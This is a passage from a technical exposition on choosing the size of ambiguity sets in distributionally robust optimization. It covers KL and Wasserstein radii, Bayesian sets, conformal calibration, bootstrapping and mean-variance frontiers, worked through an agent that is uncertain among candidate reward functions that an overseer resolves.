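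For small radii, the worst case is about $m-\sqrt{2r}\,s$, so when $m$ is above $\mu$ the ball reaches a weighting with value $\mu$ at a radius of about $(m-\mu)^2/(2s^2)$. Over repeated samples of $N$ cases, the error $m-\mu$ is approximately normal with standard deviation $s/\sqrt N$. Therefore

$$2N\cdot\frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2s^2}=\left(\frac{m-\mu}{s/\sqrt N}\right)^2$$

is approximately the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The radius is then

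$$r=\frac{\chi^2_{1,\,1-\eta}}{2N}.$$

This is Ben-Tal's radius with one degree of freedom instead of $m-1$, where $m$ is the number of candidates. With 80 resolved cases and 95% confidence, it is 0.024 for either 3 or 101 candidates, while Ben-Tal's rule gives 0.037 for 3 and 0.78 for 101.

In the running example, the difference changes the decision. The agent takes B at a radius of 0.037 and A at 0.024. Lam uses the swapped KL ball, under which A leads only narrowly at 0.024, by 5.88 to 5.83.

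Lam tested both radii on a newsvendor who always orders 30 units and has 30 observations of demand, repeating the experiment 1,000 times for several numbers of possible demand levels. The intervals were meant to contain the true expected loss 95% of the time. Intervals from the truth-covering ball contained it in 99.6% of runs with five demand levels and in practically all runs with ten or more. Intervals from the smaller ball, which uses one degree of freedom, contained it in between 94% and about 95% of runs. If demand is continuous, the smaller ball cannot contain the true distribution, because it only reweights observed values, but its intervals still came close to 95% coverage once there were 50 observations.

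These intervals guard against both overestimates and underestimates, but a performance guarantee only has to prevent overestimates. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) shows that a 95% one-sided guarantee needs only the 90% quantile, 2.71, instead of the 95% quantile, 3.84. Using the smaller quantile would reduce the agent's radius to 0.017.

### One policy or all of them

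Lam's result with one degree of freedom applies to a decision fixed before the data arrive. An agent that uses the same data to choose among policies faces the optimizer's curse, so it needs worst-case values that are valid for all its policies at once.

That requires a somewhat larger ball. When Lam checked 20 order quantities together, with 80 observations and five demand levels, the radius based on one degree of freedom covered all 20 true values in 86.8% of runs, and the truth-covering radius did so in 98.8%. He therefore replaces the chi-squared quantile with a quantile of the *largest* squared error among the decisions, with each error divided by its standard deviation. He estimates the correlations between the errors from the data, and the resulting radius covered all 20 values in 95.0% of runs.

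The increase in radius depends on how differently the decisions respond to the same sampling errors. The values of policies A and B have a correlation of 0.99 under the nominal weights, so a record that overstates the value of one nearly always overstates the value of the other. C's value is certain. Covering all three policies requires a radius of about 0.0255 instead of 0.024. The agent still chooses A at that radius, though under the swapped ball B overtakes A at a radius of 0.026.

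At the other extreme, suppose the agent has so many policies that their values can vary across the candidates in every possible way. The largest squared error then has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are free weights, so the radius is the same as Ben-Tal's. The radius is therefore smaller than Ben-Tal's when the agent has few policies, or many similar ones.

Duchi and colleagues also reach one degree of freedom, but their interval covers the value of the *best available* decision and requires that decision to be unique. If a short list of policies has a unique best one, an agent with enough data will almost certainly choose it, so the best policy's value and the chosen policy's value become the same. If two policies are exactly tied for best, the one-sided guarantee can fall below its stated level. This exception is important because the choice of radius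 matters most when policies are nearly tied.

Both results also hold exactly only in the limit of many observations. Duchi and colleagues simulated several problems 1,250 times each, with intervals meant to have 95% coverage:

| Observations | Portfolio of 20 assets | Newsvendor with several items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.2% | 30.1% |
| 80 | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| 4,000 | 96.4% | 95.1% |

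In a problem about extreme losses from a heavy-tailed distribution, coverage was 48% with 80 observations and took about 100,000 to approach 95%.

Something similar can happen to the agent. Suppose a fourth candidate is right 1% of the time, and A is worth −1,000 under it. There is a 45% chance that 80 resolved cases include no instance of it. If that happens, a ball that only reweights recorded candidates gives A a worst case of about 6, while A's true value is about −2.7. If the fourth candidate is on the list, the swapped ball can give it up to 2.4% of the weight even when it appears in none of the cases, and the bound holds. A small radius is therefore reasonable for candidates with similar stakes, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster.

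### Smaller Wasserstein balls

The radius can be reduced by more for Wasserstein balls, because the radius needed to cover the truth shrinks slowly with the sample size $N$ when the uncertain quantity has many dimensions. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that with a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, the true expected loss exceeds the computed worst case by at most a term of order $1/N$, for all decisions at once. Unlike the results above, this one holds at finite sample sizes.

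Gao assumes that the loss cannot change too steeply as the uncertain quantity changes. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the loss must be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the uncertain quantity moves. For the version based on squared distances, the slope of the loss must be Lipschitz. The theorem also puts conditions on the true distribution, and the constants depend on how varied the set of decisions is.

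When rewards are weighted sums of features, the conditions on the loss are easy to meet. A policy's value is linear in the coefficients $\theta$, so its slope is constant, and it is Lipschitz as long as the policy's expected feature totals are bounded. An agent whose rewards depend on ten numbers could halve its radius by going from 80 resolved cases to 320, instead of the 81,920 that the coverage formula requires. But the agent could get most of this gain without Gao's theorem, because it only has to cover the mean of $\theta$. The theorem is more useful for objectives that depend on the whole distribution.

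In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) instead want the ball to contain at least one distribution under which the truly optimal decision would be optimal. The smallest radius that achieves this varies from sample to sample, and they use its 95% quantile.

Estimating a mean is the simplest case. The smallest change that gives a record a different mean is to shift every value by the difference, so the distance is the error in the sample mean. If the baker estimates average demand from 60 days of data with a standard deviation of 40 loaves, the radius is $1.96\times 40/\sqrt{60}$, or about 10 loaves. Blanchet and colleagues extend this calculation to linear and logistic regression, where the radius determines how strongly the method penalizes large coefficients. Choosing the radius this way performed about as well as cross-validation,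 which has to try many penalties on held-out data. Gao points out that their guarantee is only asymptotic.

The criterion suits decisions that vary continuously, such as regression coefficients, because any sampling error then moves the apparent optimum away from the true one. It works badly when the choice is among a few distinct policies. If the nominal weights in the running example are true, A has the highest average in about 99% of records of 80 cases. A ball of radius zero meets the criterion in all of those records, so by this criterion the agent needs no protection, even though the sample average can still overestimate A's value.

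### The Bayesian shortcut

A Bayesian guarantee doesn't have to cover all policies at once. In the guarantees so far, the truth is fixed and the record varies over imaginary repetitions, so the chosen policy varies too. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it to a *posterior* when it sees the record. The record is then fixed, and so is the policy the agent computes from it, so the agent only needs a posterior probability of 95% that this one policy is worth at least its computed worst case.

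*Near-Optimal Ambiguity sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gupta, 2015) finds the smallest convex set that gives such a guarantee in the limit of large amounts of data. Every other convex set with the same guarantee contains it, and sets based on confidence regions are always significantly larger. The results in the published version, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply when a finite number of parameters determines the true distribution.

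A normal approximation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the posterior is normal with $d$ free weights. To guarantee each policy's value separately, the set must extend 1.645 standard deviations in every direction. To contain the true weights with probability 0.95, it must extend $\sqrt{\chi^2_{d,0.95}}$ standard deviations. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{d,\,0.95}}}{1.645},$$

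which is 1.5 for three candidates, 2.6 for 11 and 6.8 for 101. For large $d$ it grows like $\sqrt d$. KL radii grow with the square of the width, so the corresponding ratios between them are 2.2, 6.8 and 46.

With a uniform prior over the weights of the three candidates, the agent is 95% sure that A is worth at least about 6.0 and that B is worth at least about 5.9, so it chooses A. The prior has little influence here because it counts for only three extra cases. With 101 candidates, a uniform prior would count for 101 extra cases, more than the 80 real ones, so the agent's guarantee would depend mostly on an arbitrary prior.

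*Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) also builds ambiguity sets from Bayesian beliefs, because averaging over those beliefs can lead to poor decisions when observations are few or noisy. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) shapes the set to fit the costs of the decision problem.

### When errors can differ from state to state

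So far the opponent has chosen one distribution for the whole problem. When decisions are made in sequence, the opponent might choose again at every step, which raises another question about how large the set should be. The standard model of such problems is a *Markov decision process*, in which *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A robust version replaces the transition probabilities for each state and action with an ambiguity set. The sets are *rectangular* if the opponent can choose the worst probabilities from each set independently of its other choices.

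Rectangular sets make the calculation easy, since the agent can find the worst case one state at a time. But they assume that every estimate is wrong in the most harmful direction at once. Standard confidence regions make this worse by being large themselves. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ observations of a state and action, a common rule allows the absolute changes in the probabilities to add up to

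$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{S\,A\,2^S}{\eta}}.$$

With 20 states, two actions, 80 observations of each state-action pair and 95% confidence, this is 0.72, so the opponent can redirect 36% of the probability after every action.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that confidence regions protect against far more than they need to. A confidence region gives a valid bound for every policy and every way of valuing the next states. But the agent only has to bound the value of the one policy it will use, with the values it has computed for that policy.

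The method, RSVF, relies on the same fact as empirical likelihood. For given values of the next states, a set is safe if it contains at least one list of transition probabilities with a low enough expected value. The posterior determines what counts as low enough. But the values depend on the policy, which depends on the sets, which depend on the values. RSVF therefore starts with one guess at the values and builds the smallest sets that are safe for it. It then computes the best policy for those sets, adds that policy's values to the ones the sets must be safe for, and repeats until the sets are safe for the latest values too. The procedure may never finish, in which case the agent can fall back on ordinary Bayesian regions.

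Petrik and Russell first tested the methods on a single transition to five states with known values, aiming for bounds that would fail 5% of the time. Bounds from the confidence regions never failed, while RSVF's failed at the intended rate. In two full decision problems, a standard test called RiverSwim and a model of population control, RSVF gave tighter bounds than the other robust methods. But none of the robust methods' bounds ever failed in these problems, so even RSVF was too cautious. Petrik and Russell suggest that moving beyond rectangular sets would help.

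The experiments measure performance by the gap between the computed bound and the value of the truly best policy. They therefore show that RSVF gives better estimates of what a policy is worth, but not that its policies perform better.

### One wrong reward or many

Petrik and Russell treat rewards as known. With uncertain rewards, a rectangular set lets a different candidate be right in every situation, which has the same effect as taking the lowest reward-model score separately for each response. The alternative is to hold one candidate fixed throughout. For any policy,

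$$\min_i\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\min_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is the plain minimum, and the right side is its rectangular version.

A rectangular set can make a task look much worse than it is under any single candidate. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent has ten candidate rewards. Each candidate gives −5 to a different step and 1 to each of the other nine. Whichever candidate is right, the task is worth $9-5=4$, so the agent should do it. Under the rectangular set, which allows a different candidate at each step, the worst case is −5 for every step and −50 for the whole task, so the agent does nothing, even though no candidate gives −5 to more than one step.

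The appropriate set depends on why the candidates disagree. In CoinRun, the right reward was either "get the coin" or "get to the right" in every level, so the agent should hold the candidate fixed. If a reward depends on several unrelated concepts, each may fail in a different situation, and a fixed candidate from a short list could miss some combinations. But even then, a rectangular set is very cautious. If each of ten steps independently had a one in ten chance of being objectionable, all ten would be objectionable in only one in ten billion tasks.

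Convenience is also a weaker argument for rectangular sets when only the rewards are uncertain. A policy's value under each candidate is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the agent can randomize, finding the policy with the highest worst-case value over a fixed list of candidates is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently when the number of states is moderate.

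### Which candidates the agent can merge

In the running example, the agent could merge $R_1$ and $R_2$ into one candidate by averaging them in the observed two-to-one ratio. This leaves two candidates and only one free weight, so Ben-Tal's rule gives a radius of 0.024, and the agent takes A. In general, the agent does not need to separate candidates that rank the available policies alike and by similar margins. Merging them also means the overseer only has to say whether $R_3$ was right.

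The margins matter because two candidates can both rank A above B and still differ in how much weight on a third would reverse that ranking. If $R_1$ and $R_3$ were the only candidates, B would overtake A once $R_3$ had a weight of 0.20. With only $R_2$ and $R_3$, a weight of 0.14 would be enough. At a radius of 0.024, the weight on $R_3$ can reach 0.17, so the merged list supports A only if the ratio between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is roughly right.

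The reduction in radius also depends on the policies the agent has now. Suppose it discovers a policy E, worth 14 under $R_1$, −6 under $R_2$ and 3 under $R_3$. E's nominal value is 6.9. Under the true weights assumed at the start of this section, E is worth 4.5, but the ball of radius 0.024 gives it a worst case of 4.9. The guarantee fails because E's value depends on the distinction that could be ignored for A and B. The truth-covering radius of 0.037 gives a valid worst case of 4.4.

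The agent needs a radius of about 0.032 to cover E along with the other policies, and at that radius it prefers B to A. So E changes the decision even though the agent does not choose it.

An agent that has kept its full record can recalculate the radius whenever it gains a new policy. If the overseer recorded only whether $R_3$ was right, the agent knows that $R_1$ and $R_2$ were right 72 times in total, but not how often each was, so E's average could be anything from −5.1 to 12.9.

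## Setting the size with held-out cases

The radii in the last section depend on large-sample approximations or on a prior. An agent with enough resolved cases can instead hold some out and use them to find out how large the set should have been.

### Cross-validation of the radius

The simplest procedure is *holdout*:

1. Set aside some of the resolved cases, say 16 of the 80.
2. Calculate the nominal weights from the other 64.
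3. Find the best policy at each of several radii, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.
4. Work out what each policy would have earned on average in the 16 held-out cases, and keep the radius with the highest average.

*k-fold cross-validation* makes the chosen radius less dependent on a single split. The agent divides its record into $k$ equal parts, called folds, holds out each one in turn, and keeps the radius with the highest average score across the folds.

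If the nominal weights in the running example are true, B does better than A on a set of 16 held-out cases about one time in six, and only when $R_3$ is right in at least three of them. When that happens, the preferred radius of a KL ball moves from below the break-even size of about 0.031 to above it. If the preferred radius jumps like this between folds, the folds are too small to determine it.

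Averaging over the folds removes the jumps, but here it also removes the protection. Each case is held out exactly once, so a radius that leads to the same policy in every fold gets that policy's average over the whole record as its score. That average is 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B, however the agent divides the cases. Cross-validation therefore picks a radius small enough that the agent chooses A, and zero does as well as any other. It can favor a larger radius only when sampling error changes the policy from fold to fold, as it does for an investor who can adjust her portfolio continuously.

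Choosing the radius by held-out performance loses the coverage guarantee, because the agent picks whichever radius earned the most. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a decision made with a tuned radius is still protected against every distribution in the ball, but the ball is no longer guaranteed to contain the true one. The winning score also tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy estimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. An unbiased estimate needs a separate set of cases that weren't used to choose the radius.

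In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the next day's returns on 20 stocks and to set a Wasserstein radius that varied with the state of the market. The training rewarded accurate forecasts, a radius near the 90th percentile of the forecast errors, a small radius and a profitable portfolio. On 515 later days, the error stayed within the radius 75.5% of the time, short of the 90% target. Guo attributes the shortfall to the penalty on large radii and to selecting the model partly by its decisions.

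The smaller sets did not earn more. With an average radius of 24, the portfolio gained 26.3% a year, compared with 27.5% for the same forecasts with a radius fixed at 35. When Guo removed the calibration term from training, the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. These results come from one test period, but they suggest that a system that sets its own radius needs an explicit training term to keep it large.

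### The bootstrap

The bootstrap that Hu and colleagues preferred for sizing an ellipsoid can also set the radius of a KL ball. The agent resamples its 80 cases with replacement a few thousand times, computes each resample's KL divergence from the original frequencies, and uses the 95th percentile of those divergences as the radius. With three candidates, the result is close to the chi-squared radius of 0.037, because both methods estimate the same sampling error.

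A second version aims at a performance guarantee. Each new record leaves out about 29 of the 80 cases on average, and the agent can use these as held-out cases. It increases the radius until the computed worst case is no higher than the held-out average in 95% of the repetitions. In the running example, a normal approximation puts this radius at about 0.08, so the agent takes B. The one-sided rule of Duchi and colleagues gave a radius of only 0.017. The radius is larger here because it also has to make up for the noise in an average over 29 cases.

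Neither version guarantees its stated coverage for a record of a given size. In the paper on learned centers and radii, Guo tested bootstrap radii on 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems with between 20 and 500 observations each. The balls were meant to contain the true distribution 95% of the time and did so 91% of the time. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems with five assets, they never contained it, according to an approximate measure of distance. This is probably because the redrawn records contain only points from the original record, so the distances between records don't reflect how far the original is from a distribution that also fills the gaps between its points.

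### Conformal calibration and the 19-case minimum

*Split conformal calibration* gives a guarantee that holds exactly for small records. The agent goes back over $T$ past situations. In each, it measures the distance between its nominal reward, which it must have built without that case, and the reward that turned out to be right. It sorts these distances as $d_{(1)}\le\dots\le d_{(T)}$ and uses as its radius

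$$r=d_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (T+1)(1-\eta)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is $T+1$, the radius is infinite.

The guarantee requires the past distances and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that all orders of arrival are equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new distance is equally likely to have any rank among the $T+1$, so the probability that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest past distance is $k/(T+1)$, which is at least $1-\eta$. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

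The agent also needs a minimum number of cases. With $T$ past distances, the new one is the largest with probability $1/(T+1)$, and without further assumptions nothing limits how much larger it is. A finite radius with 95% coverage therefore requires $1/(T+1)\le 0.05$, or at least 19 cases. The minimum is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage.

Take the agent that was choosing between policies G and H with nominal coefficients $(1,0.5)$. With Euclidean distances, it preferred G up to a radius of 0.93, H up to 1.11, and doing nothing beyond that. Suppose its 19 past distances are

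0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.51, 0.58, 0.64, 0.73, 0.85 and 0.98.

For 95% coverage, $k=20\times0.95=19$, so the radius is the largest distance, 0.98. The worst-case value is then 0.60 for G and 0.72 for H, so the agent takes H. For 90% coverage, it would use the 18th smallest distance, 0.85, and take G. The 95% radius depends only on the case with the largest distance. If that distance had been 0.90, the agent would have taken G, and if it had been 1.20, the agent would have done nothing. With 39 cases, it could use the second largest distance, and a single outlier would matter less.

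As in the last section, the agent can often use a smaller radius by measuring only the errors that affect its policies. Suppose that in the worst of the 19 cases the nominal coefficients were also $(1,0.5)$, the right ones were $(1,-0.48)$, and the available policies were G and H. The distance between the coefficients is 0.98, but G's value was 0.98 points too high and H's was 1.96 points too high. Dividing these errors by the penalties per unit of radius, 8.06 for G and 5.39 for H, shows that a radius of 0.12 would have been enough for G and 0.36 for H. An agent that records the larger of these two radii for each case can apply the same rank argument to them.

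Conformal calibration aims to include the right reward for the next case with a chosen probability. With a short list of candidates, this again means choosing which ones to include. Suppose the agent adds candidates in order of their nominal weight until it reaches 90% coverage, and that it set the weights without using its 80 cases. The rank formula requires the list to include the right candidate in at least $\lceil 81\times0.9\rceil=73$ of the 80 cases. $R_1$ and $R_2$ account for 72, so the agent has to add $R_3$, and using the plain minimum over the list then leads it to do nothing. Conformal calibration is more useful when rewards can be wrong by degrees.

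### What counts as a case

Each resolved case counts as one data point for calibration. An overseer might compare 50 pairs of actions in a single situation, but all 50 answers depend on the same right reward, so together they give only one measurement of how far the nominal reward was off.

Suppose the agent has 50 comparisons from each of four situations. If it treats them as 200 separate cases, the formula gives a finite 95% radius. But if the errors differ mainly between situations, the next situation has a one in five chance of being worse than all four, so even a radius as large as the largest observed error gives only about 80% coverage. Cross-validation must also keep all comparisons from one situation in the same fold. Otherwise the agent tests its radius on situations whose answers it has partly seen.

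A resolved case also has to reveal the right reward, or something that can stand in for it. In an ordinary DRO problem nobody learns the true distribution, even afterwards, so Guo says that learning a radius requires simulated problems, repeated environments or a substitute for the true distance whose error is controlled. An agent is in a better position than this if an overseer eventually tells it the right reward. If it sees only her decisions, it has to calibrate on those instead. With fewer than 19 cases, it needs some other basis for a 95% radius.

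### Coverage for the record at hand

The 95% in the rank argument is an average over all the records the agent might have had, and its actual record may happen to contain unusually small distances. With probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, all 19 past distances fall below the true 95th percentile, and the radius then covers less than 95% of new cases.

Long and colleagues study a stronger guarantee, which requires at least a stated share of calibration sets to give the intended coverage. To have 95% confidence in 95% coverage, the agent needs $0.95^T\le0.05$, or 59 cases instead of 19. They compared the two guarantees using a classifier that returned a set of possible labels for each photograph. They calibrated it on 1,000 images, tested it on 49,000 others, and repeated this 1,000 times with a target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal calibration averaged 90.1% coverage, but only 54.7% of the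 calibration sets reached 90%. With a correction based on exact binomial probabilities, 90.4% of them did, and the average number of labels per photograph rose only from 1.8 to 2.0.

The same paper compares conformal calibration with Wasserstein DRO. Both take a percentile of the past errors and increase it. The conformal method moves up to a higher-ranked error, while DRO adds a radius to the percentile. The paper uses a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far any of the probability can move, instead of the average movement. The DRO threshold is finite even with one past case, but certifying it requires knowing the range of possible errors and a lower limit on how densely they fill that range. If errors are known to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten cases require a radius of 0.43 for 95% confidence. Users rarely know such limits, so they tune the radius and lose the guarantee.

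In the image test, a tuned radius of 0.03 reached the target coverage for 96.5% of the calibration sets, but for 6% of the sets it raised the threshold so high that the classifier returned all 1,000 labels. Conformal calibration is therefore the better default for an agent with several dozen comparable cases. The DRO addition is worth considering when the agent has fewer cases, but to give a finite result, it must assume something about errors larger than any the agent has seen.

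### Reliable radii and better decisions

A single radius for every situation is wasteful if the agent can tell that some are more familiar than others. Guo uses a model to predict the distance based on features of the problem, then applies the rank argument to the amounts by which the actual distances exceed the predictions. The new radius is the new prediction plus the $k$-th smallest of these excesses, or zero if the sum is negative. Guo's theorem gives this radius the same guarantee across exchangeable problems however bad the predictions are, though bad predictions make the radius larger. The agent needs separate cases to train the predictor, in addition to the minimum of 19.

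The theorem held up in controlled tests. In the newsvendor problems, averaged over five kinds of demand and five sample sizes, the calibrated balls contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, although the predicted radii had already achieved 95.6% without calibration. Coverage for individual combinations ranged from 84% to 98%, so the set can be regularly too small for one type of problem even when the average is well calibrated.

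The decisions did not improve. Calibrated radii averaged 10.0, compared with 26.6 for a cautious fixed rule and 6.5 for the bootstrap. Average regret was 1.22, compared with 0.68 for the bootstrap around the observed frequencies. The learned center caused this difference, because the radius does not affect the order in these newsvendor problems. In the portfolio problems, calibration raised coverage from 81% to 95% but did not detectably change regret. That coverage is also less certain, because Guo's approximate distance was off by 25% on average in a check of ten cases.

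Guo then tried the method on real portfolios with 12 calibration periods. The formula gives $k=\lceil 13\times0.95\rceil=13$, one more than the number of periods, so the 95% radius was infinite, which made the conformal versions unusable. An agent with only a few resolved cases will most likely get the same result. With enough cases, a calibrated radius improves the agent's decision only if the old radius was on the wrong side of a break-even size.

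### Correcting the set before enlarging it

If held-out cases show that the nominal distribution is wrong in a consistent way, correcting it may be better than widening the set around it. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take a fixed forecasting model and record each held-out outcome's percentile in its forecast. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the top tenth. If a fifth do, the model gives high outcomes half the probability it should. The method fits a curve to these percentiles and uses it to shift the outcomes in every distribution in the set, which changes both the set's center and the ground distance.

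They tested this in four simulated settings in which a Gaussian model was wrong about the location, spread or tails of the outcomes. When only the location had shifted, refitting the model eventually worked about as well as correcting the sets. In the other three settings, the refitted model stayed wrong and its decisions had higher regret. On power-outage records from a utility in Indianapolis, the corrected sets gave lower and steadier regret than either a fixed or a regularly refitted model over most of the period. They tuned every method's radius to 90% coverage on earlier or separate data, so these results compare the methods' decisions and do not test a guarantee.

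Zhou and colleagues suggest sizing the corrected set with a bootstrap that redraws whole cases and refits the curve each time. The bootstrap measures how much the curve varies but not whether the smoothing has distorted it, so they add an allowance equal to the change in the curve when they halve the smoothing. This allowance is a practical check and does not prove coverage.

The method handles outcomes that are single numbers, so it does not apply directly to reward functions with many coefficients. An agent with a list of candidates can use a simpler method, which is to look at past situations where it gave a candidate a weight of about 0.1 and count how often that candidate was right. If the candidate was right one time in five, the agent should raise the weight on $R_3$ to 0.2. B then has the highest expected value without any ambiguity set.

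### Situations unlike the earlier ones

Exchangeability is hard to justify for an agent whose concepts have just splintered, because splintering happens when a situation differs from earlier ones. Long and colleagues calibrated their classifier on clean photographs and tested it on versions with added noise. With a 90% target, coverage averaged 87% under the mildest noise and 50% under the strongest. In a test by Guo with a 95% target, coverage was 94.7% when conditions stayed within the range of the training data, 76.2% when they went above it, and 19.4% when the forecasting model had the wrong form.

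If the agent knows that errors in the new situation exceed the earlier ones by at most some amount, it can add that amount to the radius. It cannot estimate this amount from the resolved cases, because they all come from before the change. Methods that widen the set after each miss recover from such changes. In one of Guo's simulations, an adaptive rule covered 94.9% of 1,500 steps, while a fixed conformal radius covered 59.3%. But the rule needed 123 observations to recover after an abrupt change, and an agent facing a single irreversible choice gets no such observations.

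The agent can at least calibrate on past situations that were new to it at the time, using the nominal reward it held in each before learning the answer. If it calibrated on nineteen routine situations instead, the resulting radius would probably be too small for unfamiliar ones.

### When the judge is a learned reward model

Resolving cases by hand is expensive, so a developer may use a second reward model to determine which reward was right. The distances are then measured from the second model's reward. Two models trained on the same human comparisons are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and these cancel out of the distance between them.

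Suppose the agent is uncertain about one coefficient. Its own estimate and the judge's each have a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$. The difference between the estimates has standard deviation $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With enough cases to find the 95% radius precisely, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Radius | True coverage |
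|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 62% |

When the errors are independent, the judge's mistakes add to the measured distances and make the radius larger than necessary. Above a correlation of 0.5, the shared errors matter more and the radius is too small. Using more cases does not correct this. Checking the radius on further held-out cases does not reveal the problem if the same judge scores them, because measured coverage is then 95% in every row.

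Guo's result on substitute measurements implies that coverage with such a judge is at least $1-\eta-\gamma$ if the measured distance is smaller than the true one in at most a fraction $\gamma$ of cases. Adding an upper limit on the judge's error to every measured distance makes $\gamma$ zero, but someone has to know that limit. Alternatively, people can check a sample of the judge's cases to put a limit on $\gamma$. To keep 95% coverage with $\gamma$ at 2%, the agent needs $\eta$ at 3% and therefore at least 33 cases scored by the judge. To be 95% confident that $\gamma$ is no more than 2%, it also needs people to check 149 cases and find no distance that was too small. An agent with 149 cases checked by people could calibrate on them directly and would not need the judge.

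## Measuring what a larger set costs

Held-out cases can show how reliable a set is, but not whether the reliability is worth its price. To see the price, the agent can find the policy it would choose at each size and record that policy's mean under the nominal weights and how much its value varies across the candidates. Plotting these two numbers against each other gives a *frontier*. In the running example it has three points:

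| Policy | KL radius at which the agent chooses it | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 0.031 | 7.4 | 5.87 |
| B | 0.031 to 1.30 | 6.2 | 1.47 |
| C | above 1.30 | 3 | 0 |

Going from A to B lowers the mean by 1.2 and the standard deviation by 4.40, so the mean falls by 0.27 for each point of standard deviation removed. Going from B to C lowers the mean by 3.2 and removes the last 1.47 points of standard deviation, a fall of 2.18 per point. These two ratios are the multipliers at which the mean-minus-deviation formula changed policies. The second is eight times the first, so the agent would need a strong reason to go from B to C.

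### Why a little robustness is cheap

The baker example shows why the first step often loses little. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 loaves, and each loaf still costs \$1 to make and sells for \$5. Her expected profit from baking $x$ loaves is $320-(x-160)^2/80$ dollars, so 160 is best.

| Loaves | Expected profit | Loss of expected profit | Fall in variance of profit |
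|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | \$320 | – | – |
| 150 | \$318.75 | \$1.25 | 10% |
| 140 | \$315 | \$5 | 20% |

Doubling the reduction in loaves doubles the fall in variance but quadruples the loss in expected profit. Expected profit peaks at 160 loaves and is flat there, so baking slightly fewer costs almost nothing, while the variance starts falling at once.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove that this holds in general for rewards that are smooth and strictly concave in the decision. They use the penalized form of the problem, in which the opponent pays $1/\delta$ per unit of divergence, so a larger $\delta$ means more robustness. For small $\delta$, the robust decision differs from the ordinary one by an amount proportional to $\delta$. With KL divergence and $n$ observations, the main effects on a new observation are

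$$\text{change in mean}\approx-\tfrac12\kappa\,\delta^2+\frac{\rho}{2n}\,\delta,\qquad \text{change in variance}\approx-2\kappa\,\delta .$$

The positive constant $\kappa$ is larger when the variance responds strongly to the decision and when the mean has a flat peak. If we leave out the term with $\rho$, the mean falls by $\delta/4$ for each unit of variance removed, and this ratio goes to zero as $\delta$ does.

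The term with $\rho$ comes from sampling error. A robust decision can vary more or less from sample to sample than the ordinary one, so $\rho$ can have either sign. If $\rho$ is positive, a little robustness raises the mean, but this gain disappears as the sample grows.

An agent choosing among policies usually doesn't start at a maximum where small changes barely lower the mean. If it can randomize between A and B, moving from A to a 10% chance of B lowers the mean by 0.12 and the standard deviation by 0.44, almost the same ratio as switching entirely to B. A little hedging lowers the mean much less than the standard deviation here because B happens to be a good compromise, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will have such a policy.

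### The bootstrapped frontier

The true frontier depends on the unknown distribution, so Gotoh and colleagues estimate it by bootstrap. They resample the record many times, find the robust decision for each new record at each value of $\delta$, and calculate that decision's mean and variance on the original record. The estimated mean is the average of these means. The estimated variance is the average of these variances plus the variance of the means, so it includes the effect of choosing a decision from an unlucky sample.

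In one example, an investor divided her money among ten industry portfolios using 50 monthly returns, from April 1968 to June 1972. At $\delta=3$, the estimated variance of her utility was 42% lower than without robustness, and her expected utility was 0.07% lower. That loss is larger than it sounds, because with this utility function and returns written as fractions, utility is always close to −1. Losing 0.07% of it is therefore equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 a year.

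They judged a $\delta$ between 2 and 5 reasonable. Choosing the $\delta$ with the best bootstrapped mean would have given $\delta=0$, which gives no protection. Sets meant to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence corresponded to $\delta$ values of 55, 58 and 63, at the very cautious end of the frontier. In three later 50-month periods, the mean and variance both fell as $\delta$ rose, which matched the frontier.

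A confidence level of 95% is not always so cautious. In the running example, the agent chooses B at that level, a compromise that gives up little. The investor's sets were probably so large because she had only 50 observations for 50 different outcomes, while the agent has 80 cases for three candidates.

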